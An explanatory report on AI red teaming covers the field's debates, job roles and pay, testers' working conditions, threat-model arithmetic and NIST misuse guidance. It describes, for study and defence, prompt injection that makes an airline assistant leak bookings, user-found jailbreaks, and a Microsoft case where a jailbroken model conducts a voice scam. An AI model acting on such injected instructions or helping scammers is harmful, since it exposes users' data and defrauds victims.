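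Traditional cybersecurity also deals with flaws that can't be patched. Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, can let one program read another's secret data. It exploits a technique that makes processors fast, and engineers have no general fix for it. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to tell one another where to send internet traffic, is insecure by design, but too much of the internet depends on it for anyone to replace it. In such cases engineers block known attacks, make new ones harder and add further layers of defence.

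Sinha and colleagues want AI teams to do the same. They suggest recording an unpatchable weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate vulnerability. Security catalogues already list kinds of weakness separately from flaws in particular products. "The model believes false claims about a user's purpose" would be a class, and the fraud-awareness story would be one entry under it. A developer could then close the entry without claiming to have fixed the whole class. The researchers also recommend designs that stay safe when the model fails, such as an airline assistant that cannot send an email until an employee approves it.

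They see one advantage over BGP: companies can still change course because they have not yet built too much on insecure AI designs. That advantage may be shrinking. Van Tuyl reported in 2026 that many organisations connect AI systems to everything they can and stop caring whether a system has more access than it needs.

The comparison fits misuse less well than it fits adversarial examples. A program that uses Spectre to read another program's memory breaches confidentiality every time, so engineers know exactly what they want to stop, even though they cannot stop it completely. A developer could probably prevent the scam script by refusing all requests about telephone fraud, but this would also turn away the instructors, as well as novelists and bank staff. Such cases are hard to fix partly because other people want the ability the scammer abuses.

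### The case for separate institutions

Others think that flaws in AI differ in kind from flaws in software. *The Difference with AI Red Teaming is We Added the Word AI*, a trade newsletter from CISO Series, cites Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, who says that traditional red teams find out whether someone can pick a lock, whereas AI red teams must find out whether the lock sometimes opens by itself for the wrong person. In *Offensive Security for AI Systems*, Harguess and Ward (2025) write that traditional systems make decisions by following rules, whereas AI models base them on patterns in data. They call security controls for traditional systems mature, and those for AI "emerging and fragmented".

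Some who hold this view want new institutions. Sinha and colleagues, who oppose the view, cite proposals for separate centres to coordinate reports of AI flaws and for separate bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws. Supporters worry that adopting cybersecurity's habits would give AI testing the wrong structure while the technology is changing fast.

The scam script shows why this worry is reasonable. A bounty that pays only for breaches of confidentiality, integrity or availability would pay nothing for it. An engineer used to closing reports once a patch is out would not know when to close one about a model that complies in 12 of 20 attempts. Whoever handles the report would also need to judge how useful the script is to a scammer, which requires some knowledge of fraud and little knowledge of code.

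Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities do not differ in kind even if the systems do, because attackers take the easiest path, whether it runs through a model or a database. Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together, which two separate organisations might miss. This is convincing for an attack on the airline, where one weakness may lead to another, but less so for the scammer, who is not attacking a computer system and whose easiest path might be a different chatbot or a hired writer.

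Both sides want companies to share what they learn. After researchers found a way to extract training data from a model, OpenAI patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same one. Sinha and colleagues blame poor coordination. Either a new centre or an existing one could improve coordination. An existing centre would already have procedures and contacts, but it would have to hire people who understand fraud, biology or other fields where models might help someone do harm.

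### Who decides what counts as harm

A third group of writers sees red teaming as a sociotechnical task, meaning its results depend on people and institutions as much as on technology. They argue that engineers cannot do it alone, partly because someone has to decide what counts as harm before anyone can test for it.

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers on red teaming and related attacks and sorted them by whether people would agree that the output under test was harmful. In 69 papers, the risks were what they called "dissentive", meaning that people may define or judge them differently, such as hate speech. Only 19 papers dealt with "consentive" risks, which they considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information. Another 14 covered both kinds and two covered neither. The researchers concluded that too much effort was going into outputs that might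 be acceptable in some settings.

Their own examples show how hard it is to separate disputed risks from agreed ones. They classed bomb-making instructions as disputed and phishing material as agreed, but OpenAI treats the first, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat the second, in nearly the opposite way. This weakens the finding that researchers chose the wrong targets, but it strengthens the case for deciding openly what counts as harm.

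At present AI companies mostly decide internally what counts as harmful. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues at Microsoft Research compare this with the early years of social media, when platforms relied on their own engineers and employees to judge harmful posts. The rule at first was roughly "Feel bad? Take it down". These platforms often underestimated the harm that women and minorities faced, because few of the people judging posts had experienced it. The researchers also warn of the strain on testers, who may have to imagine themselves as traffickers or terrorists. Their essay offers observations and a call for research, so the comparison with social media is a warning about what could happen and does not measure what AI red teams have missed.

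Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, would widen the task further. They describe red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking and want it done at seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, a team would ask whether the problem needs AI. In the airline's case, it might ask why an assistant that answers questions about bookings should be able to email other passengers. Removing that ability would prevent the attack more reliably than any amount of later testing. Majumdar and colleagues want lawyers, ethicists and managers to take part, but also say AI teams should learn from cybersecurity's decades of experience.

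Recruiting a wider range of testers does not by itself make testing deeper. In the six real exercises Feffer and colleagues examined, crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. They tended to choose areas where harmful answers were easy to get, so risks that take more work to exploit may have gone untested. Experts had more time and explored their chosen risks in more detail. The public can help decide which harms matter, but judging whether a model gives real help with malware still requires expertise in it.

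### Applications built around a model

Most organisations connect an existing foundation model to their own data and software rather than building one, and Van Tuyl says his work mostly concerns the resulting application. It typically includes a website, a login system, databases and connections to services such as email. Security teams are familiar with nearly all of this apart from the model, and with the usual mistakes. When an attacker takes over an assistant, the damage depends largely on what the assistant's own account is allowed to read and do.

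Van Tuyl's example is an attack involving Drift, a chatbot from the software company Salesloft. The attackers broke into one environment, found credentials and stole OAuth tokens, which let one service act inside another on a customer's behalf. The chatbot's connections let them use these tokens to reach further systems and sensitive data without needing an exotic attack on a model.

The model does give attackers a new way in, called prompt injection, which includes hidden instructions like those that made the airline's assistant leak bookings. Van Tuyl compares it to manipulating a person and considers it the most novel part of his work. Tight permissions still limit what an attacker gains. For example, an airline assistant that can read only the current passenger's booking cannot reveal anyone else's, however the request is worded.

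Lucas goes further in *FAFO*. He argues that measuring a model's abilities provides no assurance about the finished product, because the surrounding software can reduce or magnify the risk and companies will keep swapping one model for another. He also warns buyers that most AI red teams look at harmful content and neglect traditional information security.

This advice is useful to the airline, which knows what its assistant can access, but less useful to the model's developer, who must decide whether to release a model before knowing what thousands of customers will build with it. Lucas also thought the chance of catastrophe had been low while models were hard for consumers to use directly. Skilled attackers have less trouble using them, as the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code showed. Better permissions also wouldn't help the people the scammer calls, because the scammer needs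 only the chatbot's words and a telephone.

### Which disagreements are about words

Some of these disputes come from the term "red teaming". Security professionals use it for the most demanding of several kinds of test. Harguess and Ward rank it above penetration tests, and both above vulnerability assessments, which look for known weaknesses without exploiting them. Majumdar and colleagues emphasise a military tradition. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, the US Army taught officers to challenge their own side's assumptions, and this was also called red teaming. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) adds a third influence, technology companies' history of enlisting ordinary users to help find problems.

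The differences became easy to see in August 2023, when thousands of people signed up to test eight language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference in the United States. Their tasks included getting a model to give a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that some experts considered such prompting closer to stress testing than to cyber red teaming. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) says that its staff returned a year later and found "some clarity", but still had questions about how to do red teaming and what it could achieve. Spring and Bawa define AI red teaming as evaluation by a third party, which would exclude Microsoft's in-house team.

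The words "safety" and "security" are also used inconsistently. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, puts misuse under security, while CSET's 2023 article puts it under safety. A tester who gets the scam script out of a chatbot would do the same work under either label.

The disagreement over whether AI red teaming is a branch of cybersecurity or a separate discipline is also largely about words. Sinha and colleagues call it a branch of cybersecurity but want psychologists and virologists to help. Majumdar and colleagues call for a much broader exercise that still uses cybersecurity's methods. Their ideal teams would overlap considerably, but the label can affect budgets and legal duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, relied heavily on red teaming. Feffer and colleagues objected that the order's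 definition of the term left open which risks a test should cover and who should take part. Because a company could have satisfied such a rule with a few hours of prompting, they warned of "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them.

People would still disagree about staffing even if everyone used the same words. Someone has to decide which harms a team looks for, and Sinha and colleagues leave this mainly to the team and its host organisation, with advice from specialists. Gillespie and colleagues object to leaving such judgements to companies. Their objection is strongest where people disagree about the harm, as with hate speech, and weaker where nearly everyone agrees, as with stolen savings.

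There is also disagreement about method. Sinha and colleagues want testers to imitate particular attackers and concentrate on the most serious risks. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), AI red teams seem to aim mainly to cover all the harms a system might cause. A team with two weeks to test the airline's assistant would have to choose between pursuing card details as a thief would and trying a little of everything. The broader approach would include the well-meaning passenger with a stranger's lost phone, whom no attacker profile would cover.

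## What people in these jobs do

Choosing between one attacker and a little of everything is an early decision in a long job. Several kinds of specialist share the work, and employers advertise it under many titles. Most of the posts fall into five groups:

- A misuse red teamer attacks a model or product as a hostile user would, to find out whether its safeguards hold.
- A capability evaluator measures what the model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or absent.
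- A subject expert, such as a virologist or an experienced hacker, judges whether the model's answers would really help someone do harm.
- A safeguards engineer builds the filters, monitoring and other defences.
- A threat intelligence analyst, or threat investigator, tracks people who misuse the model after release.

One person often does two or three of these jobs.

### One release from start to finish

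Suppose the company whose chatbot wrote the scam script is preparing a new model that can also browse the web and run programs. Its staff first agree on a threat model. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, which brings in outside hackers to test its clients' systems, settles the threat model with clients early on by considering how people will use the product, how engineers have built it and which regulations apply. An image generator on a social network needs a different threat model from a medical chatbot.

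The company might choose two adversaries, a telephone scammer and someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The second calls for a specialist. OpenAI has advertised for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* with at least eight years of technical experience in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The specialist works out how an attacker might use a model at each stage, from planning and buying materials to fixing what goes wrong, and helps set the criteria for judging the results. The specialist also runs a bounty programme for outside researchers and reviews their submissions.

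Evaluators then build the tests. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute advertised for a virologist to help with this, in *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*. The virologist turns a vague question about risk into tasks with scoring rules, and has to recognise answers that sound plausible but mean little scientifically, which someone who has never worked in a laboratory could easily miss. Colleagues on the same team build tools for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability, according to the institute's *Expression of Interest* for new recruits.

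Testing can start before a product is finished. Microsoft tests both the base model and the applications built on it. Testing the base model shows early how people could misuse it, and the findings can still influence later versions. Testing an application also covers the tools and safeguards engineers have added. Before Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, dozens of the company's experts spent hundreds of hours looking for new risks, even though other staff had already tested GPT-4 itself.

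Misuse red teamers now imitate scammers. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) lists "full kill chain" attacks among the duties, meaning attacks that follow an adversary's steps through to the goal. A scammer might open a batch of accounts, get past the payment checks, obtain a script and adapt it for each victim. A tester who only prompted the model would not examine the accounts or the payments, and Anthropic names account manipulation and payment fraud as abuse that the red teamer should investigate.

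Government teams may test the model too. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, another 2026 posting, offers recruits access to several leading models before release. The team attacks the models' safeguards and shares its findings with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others. In the United States, companies can volunteer their strongest models for testing by CAISSI, a research unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists separate teams for cyber, chemistry and biology, and agent security.

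Each finding needs a write-up that somebody can act on. OpenAI expects its biosafety specialist to rank findings by factors such as severity, feasibility and novelty, then recommend next steps. The AI Security Institute wants its virologist to explain how a test might have raised a false alarm or missed a real danger, while still giving officials a clear conclusion. Microsoft's red team reports mainly to the group that makes the product, and the company's 2025 posting for a *Security Researcher II* includes managing that relationship among the duties.

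Safeguards engineers then try to fix the problem. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* role covers preventing serious cyber misuse, detecting it and acting against the people responsible. Engineers have to weigh the misuse a safeguard catches against slower answers, a less useful model and less privacy for users. A filter for scam scripts, for example, might have to scan every customer's conversations.

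After the fix, the red team attacks again. Microsoft recommends several rounds, partly because a model's answers vary and partly because developers keep changing the hidden instructions that steer it. Repeating everything by hand would take too long, so companies also hire people to automate the testing. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* designs red-teaming pipelines that test the safeguards from end to end.

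The specialists also brief the people who decide whether to release the model. None of these postings gives the specialist the power to stop a release.

Once the model is public, investigators take over. In OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* role, they combine the company's usage records with public information and data from outside suppliers to work out who is behind an attack and what role AI plays in it. Anthropic's 2025 posting for a *Technical Threat Investigator, Safeguards* focuses on influence operations. Anthropic wanted someone who could query large datasets and had tracked criminals on the dark web. Both companies expect investigators to use what they learn to improve detection. If investigators find that scammers use the new model to answer victims' questions during the call, the next threat model should include that too.

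### Pay and hiring

OpenAI also hires researchers for Preparedness, the team that measures its models' most dangerous abilities and updates safeguards to match. A copy of OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026) on an investor's job board lists the salary for one of these jobs. The table compares that salary with the others.

| Job | Employer and post | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse red teamer | Anthropic, red team engineer | $320,000–$405,000 |
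| Misuse red teamer | AI Security Institute, research engineer or scientist | £65,000–£145,000 |
| Capability evaluator | OpenAI, preparedness researcher | $310,000–$460,000 |
| Subject expert | OpenAI, biosafety specialist | $158,400–$320,000 |
| Subject expert | AI Security Institute, virologist | £65,000–£145,000 |
| Safeguards engineer | OpenAI, cybersecurity risk researcher | $380,000–$500,000 |
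| Safeguards engineer | OpenAI, risk mitigation researcher | $295,000–$445,000 |
| Threat investigator | OpenAI, threat intelligence | $230,000–$385,000 |
| Threat investigator | Anthropic, safeguards | $230,000–$355,000 |

OpenAI offers shares on top of salary. Among its roles, the biosafety specialist has the lowest salary range, despite the eight years of experience, and the top of that range is below the bottom of the cybersecurity risk researcher's. The researcher needs experience with deep learning and building safeguards at scale. This probably explains much of the gap, since companies compete for engineers with these skills whether or not they work on misuse.

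Governments pay less and restrict who can apply. At every grade of the AI Security Institute, a technical allowance on top of the ordinary civil service salary makes up more than a third of pay. The institute's virologist must pass Developed Vetting, a security check that typically requires about ten years' residence in the UK. CAISI employs only US citizens, and none of its six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026.

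Job postings describe the person an employer hopes to hire, and the actual work may differ. These postings also come from only a few rich companies and two governments. SANS (2026), which trains and certifies security staff, covered a wider market, screening 10,643 job postings in September 2026 and identifying ten AI cybersecurity roles. Employers were hiring for four of them as separate jobs, with titles including "AI Red Team Engineer". Five were existing jobs, such as incident responder or penetration tester, to which employers had added AI duties. The tenth was work that no employer had yet given a title.

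SANS sells courses, and its guide matches each role to one of them, so it has a commercial reason to tell security staff that a short course will prepare them. Its finding is still plausible for the airline, which needs someone to check what its assistant can access, but it applies less well to developers of foundation models. A search for cybersecurity roles would also probably miss a virologist who tests models.

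### How Microsoft's team changed

Microsoft has had an AI red team for longer than most companies, and the skills the team needs have changed a great deal. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar writes in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team* that he founded it in 2018. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), which draws on an interview with him, gives 2019, but 2018 is probably right because Microsoft's own accounts from 2023 and from the release of a later white paper both give that year. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that the field was so small that people joked about fitting all of it into a 14-foot catamaran.

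At first the team worked much like any other security team, imitating state-sponsored hackers and looking for ways to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of machine-learning systems. In 2020 it released Counterfit, a free tool that automates such attacks.

The team got access to GPT-4 in 2022, before the public release of ChatGPT, and found that its tools and the attacks designed for earlier systems didn't work against a large language model. Its procedures and its list of ways that AI systems fail were also out of date, and Siva Kumar writes that the team essentially had to start again.

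The team also had to reconsider who the adversary was. Curious users with no special training had found many of the most important jailbreaks, so the team added an imaginary attacker it calls "a teenager with a potty mouth". On forums where people trade jailbreaks, it found handwritten prompts but none of the computer-generated strings that researchers had devised to get past safeguards. A team with limited time could reasonably test handwritten prompts first, although attackers with more resources may not post their methods on a forum.

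To cover the new risks, the team had added a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist by 2026. A psychologist is useful for testing how a model responds to people in distress. For example, a tester may have to imitate someone grieving for a pet convincingly enough to find out whether a chatbot's answers make things worse. The team needs bioweapons expertise because it checks, before a model reaches customers, that the model cannot provide something like a recipe for spreading a deadly toxin. Team members speak 17 languages between them, which helps them find harms that someone who speaks only English would miss. A job-board copy of a Microsoft posting for the team lists chemistry, biology and nuclear physics as relevant fields, with typical US pay of $100,600 to $199,000 at the lower of two grades.

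By January 2025 the team had tested more than 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on that experience. All these accounts come from the team or its employer, so they are better evidence of how the team works than of what it has missed.

Microsoft still has a separate red team for conventional security. Pete Bryan, technical lead of the AI red team, told CSO Online that agents are bringing the two closer together, because an agent combines the weaknesses of ordinary software with those of a model.

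### When colleagues want the red team to lose

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Some worked for technology companies, and others for outside contractors, universities or government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience.

One interviewee said that on a typical day he reads about new threats in the morning, designs tests with colleagues, sets up the environment and simulates attacks. He then analyses the results, writes a report and suggests improvements to the relevant departments. In traditional security, a red team carries out the attacks and a blue team handles the improvements, but in several of these organisations the same people did both.

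Most red teams started too late to change much. Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said that it sometimes began just before release, when a serious finding can delay the product. One contractor said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the red team should let the defending blue team win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team broke into a weather prediction system and generated false disaster reports. Managers at first thought the reports might make good publicity, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The defenders had no way to repair the weakness.

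Some employers defined the job so narrowly that testers could find little. A tester of a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand forbidden terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use them. At a social media company, each tester watched for an assigned set of keywords. Checking for listed words is easy but would miss a scam script written entirely in polite, ordinary words. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would pursue the worst offender and the safest company would annoy its customers.

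Testers who worked closely with developers and knew how they had trained a model tended to look for flaws in that training, which made their attacks predictable. Outside experts did not always help. Psychologists advising on a therapy chatbot knew the standard questionnaires well, but these confused or irritated people when a chatbot asked the questions.

Automation had not relieved the pressure either. Eleven interviewees had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but did not rely on them, and some called them inaccurate or poorly suited to the task. One exception was a tester who used ChatGPT to write many versions of a small set of misinformation. His colleagues adopted the method, and their small team began to win exercises against a larger blue team.

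Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming early in development, when changes are easy to make, and studying the people who will use the product. When asked whom their work was meant to protect, the testers they interviewed gave vague answers or named only one group, such as teenagers or the company's own customers.

Seventeen interviews cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers found people through social networks and asked them to recommend others, which may have brought in testers with similar complaints. Chinese content rules also explain some of the keyword lists. The pressure to let the product pass could more easily arise elsewhere, since any company that tests just before a launch has the same reason not to want bad results.

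### The strain of handling harmful material

Testers may have to read, watch or write things that most people would avoid. Anthropic warned applicants for its 2025 investigator job that they might see sexual, violent or psychologically disturbing material, and might have to respond to urgent cases at weekends and on holidays. OpenAI asks for a biosafety specialist who is "resilient and thoughtful" with sensitive material.

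Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study gave their testers no formal psychological support. One tester said staff "have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Another felt partly to blame for the harm to colleagues who had to look at the same material. The strain was worst for people who worked with images and video, particularly those who labelled graphic or pornographic pictures for hours at a time.

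At one company, the work of testing for AI-generated pornography gradually shifted to women. The team had been mostly male, but some of the men said the work was affecting their lives, including their sex lives, and left or moved to other tasks. Managers assigned the work to women because they regarded them as more stable and less likely to resign. This account comes from a single interviewee, one of only two women in the study. Any manager could make the same decision without noticing that it is unfair, because employees who complain get moved and the rest take over their work.

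Ren and colleagues also say that testers have little power to object. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. In another case, the whole red team was four part-time interns. People in such positions may find it hard to refuse a disturbing task or ask for a break.

HackerOne recommends regular mental health support and breaks between assessments. Software could reduce people's exposure to the worst outputs by sorting them before anyone sees them. But one of Ren and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that people first have to label a great deal of harmful material to train the software. Even then, somebody must check the cases that the software gets wrong.

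These precautions are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. Ren and colleagues recorded what testers said about their distress but did not measure it, and HackerOne's advice comes from a company that sells testing. Employers could learn more by comparing sick leave and resignations among testers who handle disturbing material with those among colleagues who do not.

### Which skills are scarce

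Employers disagree about which skills are hardest to find. *AI security*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that security experience is the scarcer skill. Security professionals can learn most of the AI knowledge they need alone or on the job, because it is largely conceptual. Learning to think like an attacker takes years of practice, and most leaders in AI safety have little hands-on experience of it. On this view, companies should hire security people and teach them about AI.

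In an earlier posting for *Staff Red Team Engineer, Safeguards*, Anthropic asked for experience in penetration testing, red teaming or application security, and treated experience with AI security as a bonus. In the July 2026 version, it still requires the security background but also makes experience with jailbreaking models a minimum qualification. That suggests Anthropic now expects to find people who can do both, or has decided it can no longer wait for new staff to learn.

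Other employers put machine learning first. The AI Security Institute asks its misuse red teamers for research experience with large language models and a record of publications, and treats experience in red teaming or AI security as a plus. OpenAI lists a background in cybersecurity as "nice to have" for its cybersecurity risk researcher. Both jobs involve a lot of machine-learning research, so years of breaking into company networks would not be enough preparation for either. The institute's team develops algorithms that attack safeguards automatically, and OpenAI's researcher helps build safeguards into models and products.

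The 80,000 Hours guide also covers a wider field, including protecting model weights from theft, containing models that act against their developers' wishes, and verifying that countries keep to agreements on AI. Much of this work is closer to conventional security than persuading a chatbot to write a scam script is. 80,000 Hours also focuses on catastrophes, so it gives little weight to fraud and harassment when judging where people are needed.

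80,000 Hours considers the whole field short of staff but finds the need most acute in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. It lists red teaming as a useful skill but not among the most urgent gaps. Someone with a security background might conclude that red teaming already has enough talent and that they would do more good protecting a laboratory's weights. This argument is fairly strong at the leading companies, which can offer red teamers $400,000 a year, while most laboratories' weights were, in Ladish's view, still poorly protected in 2024.

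It is much weaker elsewhere. A team of four interns is not well resourced, and one person interviewed by Ren and colleagues said that companies trying to catch up with the market leaders put far less into security. High salaries can also be a sign of scarcity. CAISSI's hiring freeze is ambiguous too, because a government unit may stop recruiting when its teams are full or when its budget runs out.

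The shortage probably differs from job to job. Protecting weights requires security engineers, and automating attacks on safeguards requires people who have trained models. A government that wants a virologist needs one who understands AI well enough to design a test and can also pass the vetting. According to 80,000 Hours, people with both deep security experience and a real understanding of modern machine learning are among the hardest to find, and Anthropic's 2026 posting describes almost exactly that person.

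## Threat models and observed misuse

A threat model is a written description of who might use a model to do harm, by what steps, and with what access and resources. Without one, a virologist and an engineer testing the same model may have different attackers in mind. Testers use the threat model to choose their tests, and after release investigators can compare it with what people actually did.

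### Six questions about an attacker

Take the scammer who phones elderly people and persuades them to move their savings into a "safe" account. A tester could describe this threat by answering six questions, here with invented details:

- Actor: who is attacking? Four fraudsters who cannot write software.
- Aim: what do they want? About $2,000 from each victim.
- Resources: what do they already have? A list of phone numbers and a few bank accounts.
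- Access: how do they reach the model? Through a paid chatbot account, which they can replace within a day if the developer closes it.
- Steps: what has to go right? They need a convincing script, a target who believes it and sends the money, and a withdrawal before a bank freezes the transfer.
- Limiting step: which step is least likely to succeed once the earlier ones have? The withdrawal.

The answers depend on one another. A state intelligence service has far more money than four fraudsters and might steal the model's weights. If it did, closing its account would not stop it from using the model.

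The tester finds the limiting step by estimating the chance that each step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. Suppose the script works with probability 0.9, the call with probability 0.5 and the withdrawal with probability 0.1. The whole attempt then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045.

A model that writes perfect scripts raises the script step's probability to 1, but the fraud's overall chance of success to only 5%. A model that raised the chance of a successful withdrawal to 0.3 would bring the total to 13.5%. Raising a step's probability from p to q multiplies the total by q/p, so perfecting a step can multiply the total by at most 1/p. That limit is about 1.1 for the script, 2 for the call and 10 for the withdrawal, so a tester who spends two weeks on scripts is studying the step where a model can raise the total least.

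The same arithmetic applies to defences. If refusals leave the scammers with a clumsier script and lower the first step's probability to 0.6, the overall probability of success falls to 3%. If a delay on large bank transfers instead halves the last step's probability, the overall probability falls to 2.25%. The delay also works against fraudsters who don't use a model.

These are chances per call, but a model can also change how many calls fraudsters make. At $2,000 a theft, the average call brings in $90. Fraudsters lose money if each call costs them $100, but they make $80 a call if they can automate the calls for $10 each, even if nobody has become easier to fool. A threat model has to include cost and volume to account for this.

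Testers rarely know such probabilities well. If the chance of a successful withdrawal is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.3, the chance that the whole attack succeeds could be anywhere from 2.25% to 13.5%. Talking to a bank's fraud team would narrow that range far more than testing the model again. Attackers can also switch to a different route when one fails, so an estimate based on a single chain of steps may understate the danger.

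### Microsoft's scheme

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's AI Red Team describes each attack with five components: the system under test, the actor the team imitates, the attacker's methods, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and the impact. Where possible, the team matches the methods to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and in ATLAS, a companion catalogue for AI.

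One of the team's cases closely resembles the telephone scam. The system was a leading language model and the actor was a scammer. The team wrote a jailbreak that made the model accept the aim of deceiving someone and told it about persuasion techniques. They then connected the model to speech-to-text and natural-sounding text-to-speech software so that it could converse by voice. The model was vulnerable because its safety training was insufficient, and the possible impacts included lost money and stolen identities.

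This proof of concept showed that software could attempt the second step of the scam without a human caller, but not how many people would fall for it. Banks could also still block the transfers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues start with the impact and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. They argue that this is more likely to produce findings tied to real risks than starting from a favourite attack. The impact depends heavily on the product. The same model could help a novelist or summarise patients' records, and a failure in the second use would be much worse.

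A model's capabilities also determine which attacks are worth trying. Some large models can read encoded instructions that smaller models can't, so testing a small model for that weakness would waste time. Testers often try simple methods first because real attackers prefer them. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 phishing pages that had evaded a machine-learning detector. The attackers had relied on tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos.

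Microsoft's scheme allows the actor to be an ordinary user with no bad intentions, so it covers the passenger who wants to return a lost phone. It describes how an attack works but has no component for the attacker's resources or the likelihood of each step, so a team that needs to rank attacks has to add those estimates itself.

### The US government's draft guidelines

The most detailed official guidance on the whole process is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a NIST unit that later became CAISI. The guidelines are voluntary and apply mainly to a model's original developer. They cover only deliberate misuse that threatens public safety or national security, and only marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people could already do.

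The second draft has seven objectives and 20 practices.

| Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Forecast the model's abilities from similar models already in use; describe likely threats before training; estimate the likelihood and impact of each |
| 2. Plan to manage it | Match safeguards to the expected abilities; plan staff, time, security and release decisions |
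| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access | Estimate the risk of theft; keep security in proportion to it |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | Test what the model can do; have a red team attack the safeguards |
| 5. Mitigate it before release | Add safeguards in proportion to the risk; assess the risk that remains; change or delay the release if it is too high |
| 6. Monitor and respond | Look for misuse; prepare for incidents; set up reporting channels; protect outside researchers who act in good faith; pay bounties for flaws |
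| 7. Disclose practices | Publish transparency reports; share methods with other companies; report incidents |

The first objective includes a threat model, called a "threat profile", which lists the harmful task, the actor, the ways the actor could use the model and how that use leads to harm. The institute wants developers to break the task into a sequence of steps and judge how relevant the model is to each, much as in the fraud example. It also reminds them to account for existing controls, such as limits on who can buy dangerous materials.

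The institute suggests giving red teams extra access to the model or an easier task, because they may have two weeks while a criminal has a year. A harmless substitute for a dangerous task should be at least as easy as the real one, since otherwise the red team's failure would not show that an attacker would fail too. The institute also advises developers to leave a margin of safety because attackers will keep learning after release. The margin should be larger where the harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain.

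The institute admits that much of this is hard. Imitating an attacker realistically can be dangerous or unethical, for example when the attacker wants to produce a volatile substance or an intimate image of a real person. Inexpensive tests may suggest a dangerous ability that disappears under realistic conditions. Some of the necessary expertise, especially on weapons, is secret.

NIST revised the July 2024 first draft of its guidelines after more than 70 experts commented on it. In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked NIST to include a way to report incidents after release, separate predictable risks from those that depend on context, and consider misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents. The think tank IAPS recommended reordering the objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from assessment before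 training to analysis after an incident. The second draft kept seven objectives but added a diagram that matches them to stages of development. It also recommends sending verified reports of misuse to incident databases and other developers.

The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the changes and asked for risk thresholds, whose absence is the draft's main weakness. Under the draft, a developer should delay a release if it cannot manage the risk "adequately," but the developer decides what is adequate based on its own risk tolerance. A company could carry out all 20 practices, document them carefully and still release a model that most outsiders would consider too dangerous. Defenders of the draft could reply that nobody yet knows how to measure misuse risk well enough to set a threshold, and the institute's own list of difficulties supports them.

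The draft appears to have stalled. Part of its legal basis was President Biden's executive order, which President Trump rescinded within a week of the draft's publication. The comment period closed on 15 March 2025, and *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, lists the draft's status from that date as "processing consultation". Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), updated in March 2026, still described it as a draft. Developers can use it as a checklist but are not required to follow it.

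### How developers find misuse

The institute advises developers to compare their forecasts with how people use similar deployed models. Most of the public evidence for that comparison comes from the developers' own threat reports.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: automated detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes cases that began with such leads. In May 2026, a filter for dangerous biology blocked a request for help with a grant application, and investigators traced it to a platform serving dozens of researchers. In another case, a tip from a group that tracks the Wagner mercenary company exposed an account running propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

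OpenAI also depends on outsiders. WhatsApp supplied the first lead on a scam network in Cambodia, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake think tank whose website was full of copied academic work.

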